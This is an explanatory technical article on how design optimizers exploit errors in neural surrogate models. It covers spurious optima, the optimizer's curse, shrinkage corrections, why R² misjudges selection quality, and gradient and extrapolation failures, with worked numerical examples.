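# How design optimizers exploit errors in neural surrogate models

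## What does it mean for an optimizer to exploit a surrogate?

Surrogate-based design optimization searches for a good design using a fast approximate model, called a surrogate, instead of running a slow simulation or physical experiment on every candidate. In recent work, the surrogate is usually a neural network trained on designs that engineers have already simulated or tested. A common failure is surrogate exploitation, in which the search settles on a design because the surrogate overrates it, and the predicted gain shrinks or disappears when engineers check the design with the slow simulation or experiment. The word "exploitation" does not imply intent, because an optimizer is a procedure for finding high scores, and an error in a design's favour raises its score just as real merit does.

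### The design loop

A designer starts by reducing the object to a list of numbers, the design variables, which the optimizer may change within set limits. For a wing they might be the span, the sweep angle and some coefficients that describe the cross-section. An objective gives each design a score, such as its drag, and constraints rule out designs that fail some requirement, such as a minimum lift. Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *ShapeBench*, a benchmark of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, write the problem in this general form:

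minimize J(u, x) subject to R(u; x) = 0, gᵢ(u, x) ≤ 0, hⱼ(u, x) = 0

Here x stands for the design variables, J for the objective, and the g and h terms for the constraints. The symbol u describes the airflow around the shape, and R(u; x) = 0 stands for the physical equations that the flow must satisfy. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) solves these equations numerically, which takes most of the computing time. Engineers treat the CFD result as the truth about a design, so CFD is the high-fidelity evaluation here. A surrogate estimates the score, or the quantities that determine it, from x without solving the equations. The optimizer proposes designs, uses their scores to choose the next ones, and repeats this thousands of times.

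A surrogate saves a lot of time. For the passenger car in ShapeBench, one CFD evaluation takes about 90 hours on a single processor core, and one surrogate evaluation takes 0.02 hours (72 seconds). At those rates, a search of 3,000 evaluations, the budget in the benchmark's usage example, would take about 31 years of single-core time with CFD and two and a half days with the surrogate. Saving time is an old motive for using surrogates. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998) gave the example of a car-crash simulation that may run for twenty hours.

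Building the car surrogate still takes 12,000 CFD simulations, or roughly a million core-hours at the same rate, which is more than the single search would have needed. Jones (2001), in *A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces*, explains why engineers accept this. The simulations can all run in parallel, they can start before anyone has settled the exact problem, and engineers can reuse them when a constraint changes.

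### A worked example

Take a single design variable x between 0 and 1, and let the true performance be f(x) = 4x(1 − x), which the designer wants to make as large as possible. The curve rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose that all the data lie between x = 0 and x = 0.4, that the surrogate matches the truth perfectly there, and that beyond 0.4 it continues the last slope in a straight line. At x = 0.4 the true value is 0.96 and the slope is 0.8, so for larger x the surrogate predicts

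s(x) = 0.96 + 0.8(x − 0.4)

This line keeps rising, so the optimizer goes to the end of the range, x = 1, where the predicted value is 1.44. The verified value, which the high-fidelity evaluation returns for the same design, is 0. No design in the range performs worse. The best design already in the data has a value of 0.96, so the designer would have done far better to keep it.

The point x = 1 is a spurious optimum, a design that is optimal for the surrogate but not for the high-fidelity evaluation. The prediction gap is the predicted value of the selected design minus its verified value, here 1.44 − 0 = 1.44. (When a lower score is better, as with drag, an error in the design's favour is a prediction that is too low, so the sign of the gap flips.) Feng, Torr and Andreis (2026), in *Online Surrogate Repair*, judge surrogates by regret, which is the true value of the best design minus the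 true value of the selected one. In the example it is 1 − 0 = 1, before the scaling they use to compare problems. One high-fidelity evaluation of the selected design is enough to find the prediction gap. Regret measures how much performance the designer lost by selecting that design, but computing it requires the true optimum, which is unknown in practice.

An ordinary accuracy test does not detect the problem here. If the designer sets aside some random points from the data and tests the surrogate on them, the held-out error is exactly zero, because those points also lie between 0 and 0.4. *Decision-Gated Surrogate-Assisted Stochastic Optimization with Independent High-Fidelity Certification for Photovoltaic Hosting-Capacity Planning* (2026) explains that held-out error describes performance on the distribution that produced the samples, while an optimizer concentrates its queries near the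 best designs and the edges of the constraints. *HFORD* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on designing inductors and transformers for millimetre-wave chips, calls the outcome an "optimization illusion". The surrogate predicts almost no mismatch between a layout and its target, but electromagnetic simulation of the same layout gives a large one, even though the surrogate's held-out accuracy is good. According to the paper, this happens outside the region that the training data cover, especially near the limits of achievable performance.

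The damage also depends on how far the optimizer is allowed to search. In the example, the surrogate's error beyond the data is 4(x − 0.4)², which is 0.04 at the true best design and 1.44 at the end of the range. If the designer had limited x to at most 0.5, the optimizer would have found the true best design using the same surrogate.

The surrogate's error at a given design limits how large the prediction gap can be there. In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026), a neural network proposes laser pulses for fusion experiments, and a surrogate of the physics code helps to score them. The surrogate and the physics code can disagree about how far a pulse misses its target by at most the surrogate's error at that pulse. This bound doesn't guarantee a small gap, because the search may choose a pulse where the error is large. The paper identifies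 this as the primary risk of putting a surrogate into the training objective.

An optimizer does not exploit errors that make a design look worse than it is, but these errors still reduce performance. When a surrogate underrates a good design, the search skips it, and checking the selected design will not reveal the loss. The photovoltaic study, which is about planning how much solar generation an electricity network can take, found this pattern in a surrogate trained only on data. The surrogate's main weakness was that it rejected a large fraction of the designs that were feasible according to the simulator, while it seldom accepted infeasible ones.

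### Three failures that look alike

A selected design can disappoint because the surrogate mispredicts the simulation's output, the simulation misrepresents the real world, or the objective omits something the designer wanted. Surrogate exploitation involves only the first kind of error. People often confuse these failures, which matters because each needs a different remedy.

Jin's *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (2005) uses the example of a turbine blade to separate the two modelling errors. The real test of a blade is a wind-tunnel experiment. Jin calls replacing that experiment with a CFD simulation problem approximation, and engineers add to it when they drop viscosity from the equations or treat a three-dimensional flow as two-dimensional. Functional approximation is replacing the CFD simulation with an explicit mathematical model that predicts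 blade performance from blade geometry. The prediction gap measures only the error from functional approximation, because the simulation's output is used as the true value.

*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of power modules, the packaged switches of high-power electronics, reports both errors. For the designs that the optimizers selected for the lowest stress in the ceramic layer, the surrogate predicted about a quarter less stress than the finite-element simulation. The simulation's own predictions of warpage differed from measurements by 15% to 34%. Because one figure is for stress and the other is for warpage, they do not show which error matters more. Two rounds of extra simulations at the selected designs removed most of the surrogate's error at the main compromise designs, but running the same simulation more often could not have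 reduced the difference between the simulation and the hardware.

An incomplete objective is a different problem, because it can produce a bad design even when every model is right. A car body that scrapes the road may truly have less drag, so the surrogate and the simulation would both give a useless car an excellent score. This can be hard to distinguish from surrogate exploitation. When optimizers in ShapeBench minimized the drag of a passenger car, they produced bodies with an unrealistic drooping rear, which Fazliani and colleagues report as likely surrogate exploitation. But the fix they propose, a ground-clearance constraint, addresses a missing requirement rather than an error in the surrogate, and the car task has no CFD evaluator to check whether the low drag is real.

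A designer who can run a high-fidelity evaluation can settle most such cases. If the selected design scores much worse in that evaluation than the surrogate predicted, the surrogate was wrong. If the score holds but the built object performs worse, the simulation was wrong. If the object performs as predicted but nobody wants it, the objective was incomplete.

Surrogate-based and simulation-based optimization can disagree for reasons other than exploitation. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026) optimized well operation both ways, and the results mostly agreed. A few cases deviated more, mainly where the solution ran near or beyond the edge of the training data. In one of these, the surrogate-based search had also followed a different path and stopped at another local optimum, a design better than its neighbours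 but not the best overall. Optimizers can stop at such designs even when the model is accurate.

### False optima in earlier work

The problem is older than deep learning. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff studied it in evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of designs by mutation and selection, when a model replaces the true score, or "fitness" (*On Evolutionary Optimization with Approximate Fitness Functions*, 2000; *A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions*, 2002). Honda Research Institute Europe, where Jin worked, describes such experiments in its patent *Approximate fitness functions*. A small neural network learned the two-dimensional Ackley function, a bumpy test function whose lowest point is at (0, 0), from 600 points left over from an earlier search. The network had a false minimum near (1, −4), and the evolutionary search converged to it.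 Adding 150 random samples to the training data fixed the problem in two dimensions. In twelve dimensions, adding 450 random samples to 1,000 existing points did not fix it, although the network fitted its training data well. Jones (2001) found similar failures in response surfaces, the simpler fitted curves that engineers used as surrogates before neural networks became common. He fitted a quadratic to eight samples of a function with two local minima, and the quadratic's lowest point was close to neither. Evaluating the function there and refitting barely changed the curve.

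### Offline search and infill

How much harm a spurious optimum does depends on whether the search can obtain new high-fidelity evaluations while it runs. In offline search, the dataset and surrogate are fixed, and the search runs to its end without correction. Jin noted that researchers very often worked this way, assuming their model was accurate enough. With infill, the designer evaluates some of the proposed designs with the high-fidelity method during the search, adds the results to the training data and refits the surrogate. Feng and colleagues compare these options by the number of high-fidelity evaluations, Q, made in a search of T rounds. A fixed surrogate corresponds to Q = 0 and full feedback to Q = T, and their own method uses a Q far smaller than T.

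Infill uses the true value at a spurious optimum as new data for the surrogate. In the worked example, an evaluation at x = 1 returns 0. Suppose the refitted surrogate joins this point to the old data with a straight line from 0.96 at x = 0.4 down to 0 at x = 1. The surrogate no longer predicts 1.44 at x = 1, and its highest point is now at x = 0.4, where the predicted and verified values agree.

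The search has still not reached the best design. The true curve is still rising at x = 0.4, so this point is not a local peak, and evaluating the surrogate's predicted optimum again would add no information. The prediction gap can therefore be zero at a spurious optimum. Jones constructed the same kind of stall with a smooth curve through the data, and his remedy was to sample slightly to either side of the point where the search stopped. Here, an evaluation at x = 0.45 returns 0.99, and the search starts moving towards 0.5 again.

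## Why is the best-looking design usually overestimated, even by an accurate surrogate?

Choosing the design with the highest prediction favours designs that the surrogate happens to overestimate, even if its errors average zero. This does not require a defect like the one in the worked example above, where the surrogate failed because it extended a straight line past the end of its data. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about analysts who estimate the value of several investments and recommend the highest, but the same argument applies to designs.

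### The expected maximum of many errors

Suppose that N designs all have the same true value μ, and that the surrogate predicts Vᵢ = μ + eᵢ for design i. The errors eᵢ are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Since μ is the same for every design, the design with the highest prediction is the one with the largest error. Its verified value is μ, so its prediction gap equals that largest error. The average gap is

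E[max(e₁, …, e_N)] = s · m(N), with m(N) = ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below x. The product N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) is the probability density of one of the N errors landing at x and the other N − 1 lying below it. Numerical integration gives the middle column of this table.

| Designs, N | Expected overestimate | Upper bound, s√(2 ln N) |
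|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 1.18s |
| 10 | 1.54s | 2.15s |
| 32 | 2.1s | 2.6s |
| 1,664 | 3.4s | 3.9s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9s | 5.3s |

The derivation of the bound in the last column starts from the fact that, for any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of exp(λeᵢ) over all N designs. Each term in that sum has the average exp(λ²s²/2), so the sum has the average N exp(λ²s²/2). Because the exponential curve bends upwards, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so E[max] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λs²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln N). The overestimate therefore grows very slowly with the size of the search. Going from a thousand designs to a million doubles ln N and raises the bound by only 41%.

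Even when designs differ in quality, the chosen design's predicted value is, on average, at least as high as its true value. Let V be the surrogate's prediction and μ the true value, and let b be the truly best design and c the one the optimizer chooses. Then V_c ≥ V_b, because the optimizer chose c, and μ_c ≤ μ_b, because b is the best, so V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b. If the surrogate is unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, because which design is truly best does not depend on the surrogate's errors. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or more, and its average is positive if the optimizer has any chance of choosing a design other than b.

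The overestimate shrinks when the best design is clearly better than the rest. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the expected overestimate is 0.85. If their true values are 1 apart, it is 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, it is 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 for a separation of 1, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than first reported.

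Correcting a surrogate's average bias does not remove the overestimate. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) distinguish systematic bias, which an analyst could subtract from every estimate, from selection bias, which would remain. If ten options are equally good and their estimates are on average half a standard deviation too high, the option with the highest estimate is expected to be overestimated by 2.04 standard deviations, and selection accounts for about 75% of that. They also fitted their model to 5,610 decisions about transport projects and attributed only about 24% of a $2.77 billion cost overrun to systematic bias. That split depends on the model's assumptions, because nobody can observe what an unbuilt project would have cost.

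Unlike the estimates in these studies, a trained surrogate is normally a fixed function. Querying the same design again returns the same error, so an engineer cannot average the error away as with a noisy measurement. The averages in this section are taken over the surrogates that the engineer might have obtained from other training samples or other random starting weights.

### How much of the predicted gain is real

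Now let the true values vary too, following a normal distribution with mean m and variance t². A high prediction may then reflect a good design, a lucky error or some of each. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value μ, given a prediction V, is proportional to

exp(−(μ − m)²/2t² − (V − μ)²/2s²)

This is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. At the peak the slope of the exponent is zero, which means (μ − m)/t² = (V − μ)/s². Solving for μ gives

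E[μ | V] = m + [t²/(t² + s²)] · (V − m)

When both are measured from the mean, a design's expected true value is its prediction times t²/(t² + s²), the share of the variance in the predictions that comes from real differences between designs. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

Suppose the true values of N = 1,664 designs have a standard deviation of t = 4, the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of s = 3, and all values are measured from the mean. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √(16 + 9) = 5, so the highest of them is on average 5 × 3.38 = 16.9. The shrinkage factor is 16/25 = 0.64, so the selected design has an expected true value of 10.8, and the expected gap is 6.1. That gap is about 2s, compared with 3.4s for equally good designs, because the optimizer selects partly for real quality. The best of the 1,664 designs has an average true value of 4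 × 3.38 = 13.5, so the expected regret is 2.7.

Under these assumptions, searching more designs still improves the expected result. With a million designs, the highest prediction rises to 24.3 on average, and the true value of the selected design rises to 15.6. The predicted gain is always too large by the same proportion, but the real gain keeps growing. It takes a different kind of error to lead the search to the worst design in the range, as the straight-line surrogate did.

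If the assumed distributions are right, the formula needs no further correction for the design having been selected for its high prediction. The formula already takes the predictions as given, and they determine which design ranks highest. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for randomized product experiments at Meta. The result applies when a company tests many different changes and launches the ones that do well, but not when it tests a single change repeatedly and uses only the favourable results to estimate its effect. A designer would make the same mistake by scoring one design with many surrogates and reporting the highest score.

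### Why R² and held-out error do not measure selection quality

Engineers usually judge a surrogate by its mean squared error or by R², which compares the squared errors with the variation in the true values:

R² = 1 − Σ(μᵢ − Vᵢ)² / Σ(μᵢ − μ̄)²

A surrogate's R² is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it predicts the average μ̄ for every design. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves three theorems about how little one can infer from such scores about the design an optimizer selects.

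According to Theorem 1, a surrogate can have an R² as close to 1 as one likes and still select the worst candidate. To apply the theorem's construction to 1,000 designs, let 500 have a true value of 1 and 500 a true value of 0. The surrogate predicts 999 values exactly but predicts 1.1 for one design whose true value is 0. The squared errors add up to 1.1² = 1.21 and the squared deviations of the true values from their mean add up to 250, so R² = 1 − 1.21/250 = 0.995. The optimizer picks that design because it has the highest predicted value. If an engineer tests the surrogate on 100 randomly chosen designs, there is a 90% chance that the sample will exclude the faulty prediction and R² will be exactly 1.

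The theorem's converse is that a surrogate with a terrible R² can still lead the optimizer to the best design. If two designs have true values of 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 10, R² is −161, but the optimizer still chooses the better design because its choice depends only on the order of the predictions.

In Theorem 2, two surrogates have the same mean squared error. Suppose that one design out of 100 has a true value of 1 and the others 0. Surrogate A's prediction for every design is 0.2 too high or too low. It predicts at least 0.8 for the best design and at most 0.2 for any other, so the optimizer chooses correctly. Surrogate B is right about every design except one, for which it predicts 2 when the true value is 0, so the optimizer chooses that design. Both surrogates have a mean squared error of 0.04, but the regret is 0 with surrogate A and 1, the maximum, with surrogate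 B.

An identity that Ma and Zhao restate from earlier work shows which errors do matter. With b again the best design and c the selected one,

μ_b − μ_c = (μ_b − V_b) + (V_b − V_c) + (V_c − μ_c)

The left-hand side is the regret. The middle term on the right is never positive, because the optimizer chose c. So the regret is at most the amount by which the surrogate underestimates the best design plus the amount by which it overestimates c. An accuracy score averages the errors at all N designs, so the errors at these two hardly affect it.

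Both constructions rely on a single freak error, but real surrogates may err more regularly. Theorem 3 covers this case. If the errors average zero and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the expected overestimate of the selected design is at most 2s√(ln N), however the errors are correlated. For equally good designs with independent normal errors, it is also at least (1 − 1/e) · s · z, where z is the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N. With a million such designs, the bounds are 3.0s and 7.4s, and the exact value is 4.9s. Both bounds grow as √(ln N), so no upper bound that grows more slowly can hold in general.

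These theorems show only what is possible, and in many problems a surrogate with a better R² does select better designs. But surrogates with the same score can also produce very different outcomes in practice. In Ma and Zhao's experiments, two fits of one type of model each overrated about a quarter of random candidates by more than a set tolerance. When choosing from 1,000 candidates, one fit never selected such a candidate and the other always did.

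### When the errors are not independent and normal

A neural surrogate is usually a fairly smooth function, so neighbouring designs share much of their error. This correlation reduces the effective number of candidates. Suppose the 1,664 designs form 32 families of 52, and every design in a family has the same error. The optimizer is then choosing among 32 errors, and for equally good designs the expected overestimate falls from 3.4s to 2.1s. An error that every design shares does not affect the choice, but it still shifts the predicted value.

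Correlation also keeps the overestimate finite when the design variables are continuous and the number of possible designs is infinite. Ma and Zhao note that metric entropy then replaces ln N. Metric entropy measures how many distinguishable regions the design space contains. If errors become unrelated once two designs differ by half the range of some variable, 20 design variables give roughly 2²⁰ regions, or about a million, and the expected overestimate is again near 4.9s.

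Similar designs also have similar true values, which lowers the shrinkage factor. If an optimizer is comparing minor variations on one wing, the true differences between them may be smaller than the differences in error, and the factor is then below one half.

Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, do more damage than normally distributed ones. If the probability of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³, the largest of N independent errors grows roughly as the cube root of N. Going from 32 designs to a million then multiplies the largest error by about 31, compared with about 2.4 for normal errors. Heavy-tailed errors can also eliminate the real gain from selection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. The paper is about learned reward functions for language models, but two of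 its theorems apply to any such sum. They describe what happens when only the options scoring above a threshold are kept and the threshold rises without limit. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value of the remaining options falls back to the average of all the options, because an extreme score is almost always the result of one extreme error. If the error's tail falls off quickly, as it does for normal errors, the expected true value keeps rising, provided that true values have no upper limit.

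The damaging case is easier to reach in design because physical performance has limits and a neural network's output often does not, although whether a particular surrogate has heavy-tailed errors has to be measured. The independence assumption is also doubtful, and Kwa and colleagues concede that it seems to fail in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and constructs a case in which raising the score pushes the true value down to its minimum, so the selected option is worse than a random one.

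For surrogates, the assumption most likely to fail is that s is the same everywhere. Errors usually grow as designs move away from the training data, so the optimizer tends to select distant designs even if the surrogate has no bias there. Suppose that 1,000 designs lie close to the data and have s = 1, that ten lie far from it and have s = 3, and that all of them are equally good. The largest error averages 3.2 among the 1,000 and 4.6 among the ten. The optimizer selects one of the ten distant designs about three-quarters of the time, although they make up only 1% of the candidates. A held-out test on designs close to the data would give s = 1 and miss the larger errors far from it. If the surrogate is also biased upwards away from the data, like the straight line in the worked example, the overestimate from selection adds to that bias.

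### What a Bayesian correction can repair

Smith and Winkler proposed a more general form of the shrinkage formula as the remedy for the optimizer's curse. If s is the same for every design, the formula corrects the forecast but does not change which design is chosen, because multiplying every prediction by the same factor preserves their order. An engineer who promises a gain of 10.8 instead of 16.9 will not be disappointed on average, but the design and the regret stay the same. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the related point that, in randomized experiments, the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to estimate the winner's effect accurately or to avoid choosing the wrong winner.

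Shrinkage can improve the choice when some predictions are more reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, illustrates this with boxes of coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest label is 60. Someone who trusts the labels picks the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, but would get 50 by shrinking the unreliable labels enough. With designs, shrinkage likewise favours a good prediction close to the training data over a better but less reliable one far from it.

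The discount is accurate only if s is estimated accurately for each design. A randomized experiment provides that estimate from its own data. *SAGE* (2026), which applies shrinkage to online tests of language-model prompts, estimates a true spread of t = 1.88 percentage points from measured standard errors that average s = 3.05. At that average error, the factor is 0.28, so the correction removes almost three quarters of a result's distance from the mean. An ordinary neural surrogate returns one number per design with no standard error, so engineers usually substitute the held-out error. In the numerical case with t = 4, suppose the held-out test gives s = 1 but the error among the screened designs is s = 3. The engineer would apply a factor of 16/17 = 0.94 instead of 0.64 and revise the prediction from 16.9 to 15.9, when the expected true value is 10.8. The correction would remove only 1.0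 of an overestimate of 6.1.

The right correction also depends on the shape of the assumed distributions. Mudd and colleagues designed their correction to approach zero for extreme results so that it preserves the strongest effects. This is reasonable when measurement noise is normally distributed and a few product changes have very large effects. For a surrogate that occasionally makes enormous errors, the same rule would barely correct the least credible predictions.

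Training a second model to predict s for every design does not fully solve the problem, because that model also makes errors. An optimizer that maximizes the shrunken prediction will favour designs for which the second model underestimates s, since their predictions are shrunk too little. The estimate of s must therefore be accurate at the design the optimizer finally selects, and good average accuracy over random designs does not guarantee this.

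## How do gradient-based and evolutionary searches reach the regions where the surrogate is wrong?

The optimizer's curse arises even when an optimizer only picks from a fixed list of designs. Most design optimizers generate their own candidates, and each new candidate depends on the surrogate's predictions for earlier ones, so prediction errors also affect where the search goes. A gradient-based search follows the surrogate's slope. An evolutionary search compares predicted values across a population of designs and needs no slope, so it is vulnerable to different errors.

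### Slope errors and false peaks

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each design variable. A gradient-based search repeatedly moves a design a small step uphill, or downhill when a lower score is better. Software can compute a neural network's gradient for all variables at once with little computation, which is a large part of the appeal of neural surrogates.

Write the surrogate as the truth plus an error, s(x) = f(x) + e(x). Then

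∇s(x) = ∇f(x) + ∇e(x)

Ordinary training reduces the surrogate's error e at the training designs but does not directly limit its gradient ∇e. Even a very small error can have a steep slope if it varies over short distances.

A surrogate for f(x) = −x², whose best design is x = 0, might have an error of 0.01 sin(100x). The error never exceeds 0.01, and for designs spread evenly between −1 and 1 the surrogate's R² is 0.999. But the slope of the error is cos(100x), which reaches 1, and the surrogate's slope is −2x + cos(100x). Where |x| is above 0.5, the true slope is steeper than the error's, so the surrogate still rises toward x = 0. Where |x| is below 0.5, the error can cancel the true slope, and the surrogate has 16 local maxima about 0.06 apart. Gradient ascent that starts at x = 1 and takes small steps stops at the first one it reaches, x = 0.44, where the true value is −0.20.

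The regret is 0.20, but the prediction gap at that point is only 0.005, so a high-fidelity check of the selected design would make the surrogate look accurate. A search that found the surrogate's maximum would do much better. If the surrogate's error is at most 0.01 everywhere, that maximum can fall short of the true optimum by at most 0.02, and in this example it does so by 0.0002.

### The Rosenbrock experiment

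Berguin (2024), in *Jacobian-Enhanced Neural Networks*, observed the same kind of trap in a trained network. The test problem was to minimize the Rosenbrock function,

y = (1 − x₁)² + 100(x₂ − x₁²)²

with both variables between −2 and 2. Its minimum is 0 at (1, 1), on the floor of a long curved valley that is almost flat. Berguin trained a network on 181 points, a 9 × 9 grid and 100 scattered samples, and ran a gradient-based optimizer on it. The optimizer never reached (1, 1). Slight undulations in the valley, no larger than the network's ordinary prediction error, had created local minima that trapped it.

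Berguin's explanation is that training minimizes squared error, so it rewards accuracy where the function changes a lot and barely rewards it where the function is flat. In this problem, the function reaches 3,609 at one corner of the square but varies by less than 6 along the valley floor. An error of 0.1% of the full range is 3.6, more than half of the variation that the optimizer has to follow to reach the minimum.

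A Jacobian-enhanced network also trains on derivatives (the Jacobian is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input). For a single output, its loss at each training point is

½(s − y)² + ½ Σⱼ γⱼ (∂s/∂xⱼ − ∂y/∂xⱼ)²

The second term, which ordinary training leaves out, penalizes errors in the slopes. With every γ equal to 1, the undulations became weaker, but the optimizer still got trapped. Berguin recovered the optimum almost exactly only after a further step called polishing. This step continues the training with a weight of up to 1,001 on slopes close to zero. Polishing used the same training points, so it needed no new evaluations. It reduces accuracy where the slopes are steeper, so Berguin applies it to a network that has already learned the overall shape.

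*Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) also found that slopes matter, which adds to the limited evidence from one two-variable function. In that study, an optimizer used a neural surrogate to propose steps, and it accepted 70.3% of them when the training loss included gradient information and 14.8% when it did not.

Derivative data has to be accurate to help. Some simulations can supply exact derivatives, and adjoint methods in CFD compute them for all design variables together with a manageable amount of computation. Otherwise, engineers estimate each derivative by changing one variable slightly and running the simulation again. On another test function, Berguin found that the benefit disappeared once the average error in the derivatives passed about 7%, and that using even less accurate derivatives was worse than using none. *Why and When Neural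 Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* reported an acceptance rate of only 0.161 when the simulation itself was noisy, even with gradient information in the loss.

Even accurate derivatives constrain the surrogate only at the training points. For example, the error 0.005(1 − cos(100x)) has zero value and zero slope at every multiple of π/50 (about 0.063), so training points at those multiples would not reveal it, even though its slope reaches 0.5 between them.

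### Why more design variables make it worse

Small slope errors add up over many variables. Suppose the surrogate's error has a slope of 0.001 in each variable, and the optimizer moves each variable by 0.1 in the direction that raises the error. With one variable, this adds a false gain of 0.0001 to the predicted value. With 2,048 variables, the false gain is about 0.2. If each variable instead moved up or down at random by the same amount, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the error would typically change by only 0.0001 × √2,048, or about 0.0045.

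Held-out error also misses small slope errors that add up across many variables. Suppose a design has about 2,040 variables, each ranging from −0.5 to 0.5, and the surrogate's error is 0.001 times their sum. Over random designs, the error has a standard deviation of 0.013. At the corner where every variable is 0.5, it is 1.02, or 78 standard deviations. No random test set would contain such a design, but the gradient of the error points straight towards it. The optimizer follows that gradient only in variables whose true slopes are weaker than the slope errors, such as those that hardly affect performance. Detailed shape descriptions can have many such variables.

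The same arithmetic helps explain adversarial examples in image classification, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly, often in every pixel, so that a classifier mislabels them. Even a 200 × 200 colour image has 120,000 input numbers. The attacker uses the gradient of the classifier's output to decide how to change each pixel, just as a design optimizer uses the surrogate's gradient to change each design variable. The attacker keeps the changes small so that the correct label stays the same, whereas a design optimizer may change the design as much as its limits allow.

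The training data do not determine some of the surrogate's slopes. If every wing in the training set has the same sweep angle, the surrogate's slope with respect to sweep depends on the network's random starting weights and on the training procedure. The same happens when two variables always change together, because their separate effects cannot be determined from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, tested this on simple linear functions. Networks predicted accurately outside the training data when those data varied in all directions, but their errors there were much larger when one input stayed constant during training.

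Training data almost always leave gaps in a high-dimensional design space. In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization*, Seiler, Talabot and colleagues (2026) trained on 836 cars, each described by 2,048 numbers that a decoder network turns into a three-dimensional shape. If each car has one fixed description, the 836 cars can differ from one another in at most 835 independent directions, which leaves at least 1,213 directions in which they never vary.

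Seiler and colleagues use the term "manifold drift" for what happens when gradient descent moves a decoder's input numbers out of the small region that decodes to sensible shapes. They ran gradient descent on chairs until it had removed 70% of the volume, then measured how much the resulting chairs differed from real ones by comparing features of their rendered images. The difference score was 47 with a decoder that takes 256 numbers and 88 with one that takes 2,048, even though the objective penalized moving away from the starting chair. The two decoders also have different architectures, so the number of inputs may not explain the whole increase. The researchers computed volume directly from the shape, without a performance surrogate, so the failure was in the decoder.

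Seiler and colleagues simulated 20 cars from each method for which the surrogate predicted a 30% drag reduction. The simulated reduction was between 17% and 21% for four of the methods, though part of the shortfall arises because the surrogate predicts only pressure drag and the simulation also includes friction. The surrogate's average error in the drag coefficient was 0.048 on the cars from plain gradient descent and 0.041 on those from their own method, which repeatedly pulls designs back towards realistic shapes. The difference is modest, but the comparison leaves out some badly distorted shapes on which the simulation failed.

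### What a network predicts beyond its data

Many neural networks use ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Along a straight line leading away from the origin, each first-layer unit switches on or off at most once. After the last switch, the layer's outputs change linearly, so the same argument applies to each later layer. Far enough from the origin, the network's prediction therefore changes linearly along any such line.

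Xu and colleagues found that the straight line begins almost immediately outside the training range, which this argument alone doesn't show. When they fitted straight lines to trained networks' predictions there, R² was always above 0.99. They also proved that, under idealized assumptions about width and training, the slope of a two-layer network converges to a constant at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. Such networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

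According to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), networks with tanh units, which level off for large inputs, tend towards a constant outside the data. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network that diverged on both sides.

If the surrogate is linear beyond the data and rises in some direction, it has no peak there, so the optimizer keeps going until it meets a limit. It then continues along that limit in the other variables and usually ends at a corner of the allowed region, with each variable at its minimum or maximum. The worked example at the start, where the search went to x = 1, is the one-variable case. Image classifiers show a related effect. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko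 and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU classifiers are almost always highly confident about inputs far from their training data.

However, a surrogate can overrate distant designs without attracting the search to them. Suppose a ReLU surrogate learns f(x) = −x² from data between −1 and 1 and extrapolates beyond x = 1 with a slope of −2. At x = 3 it predicts −5 when the true value is −9, overrating the design by 4. An optimizer maximizing the prediction still never goes there, because the predictions rise towards the data. The danger arises when the true objective improves up to the edge of the data and worsens beyond it, because the surrogate can continue the improving trend.

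Searches often leave the training data because people are looking for designs better than the ones they have. *A newcomer's guide to deep learning for inverse design in nano-photonics* (2023) gives the example of mirrors made of thin layers. Most of 10,000 random stacks reflect little light, so a network trained on them will very likely fail at designing highly reflective ones. The guide recommends adding partly optimized designs to the training data, while keeping enough random ones to avoid a bias towards one type of solution.

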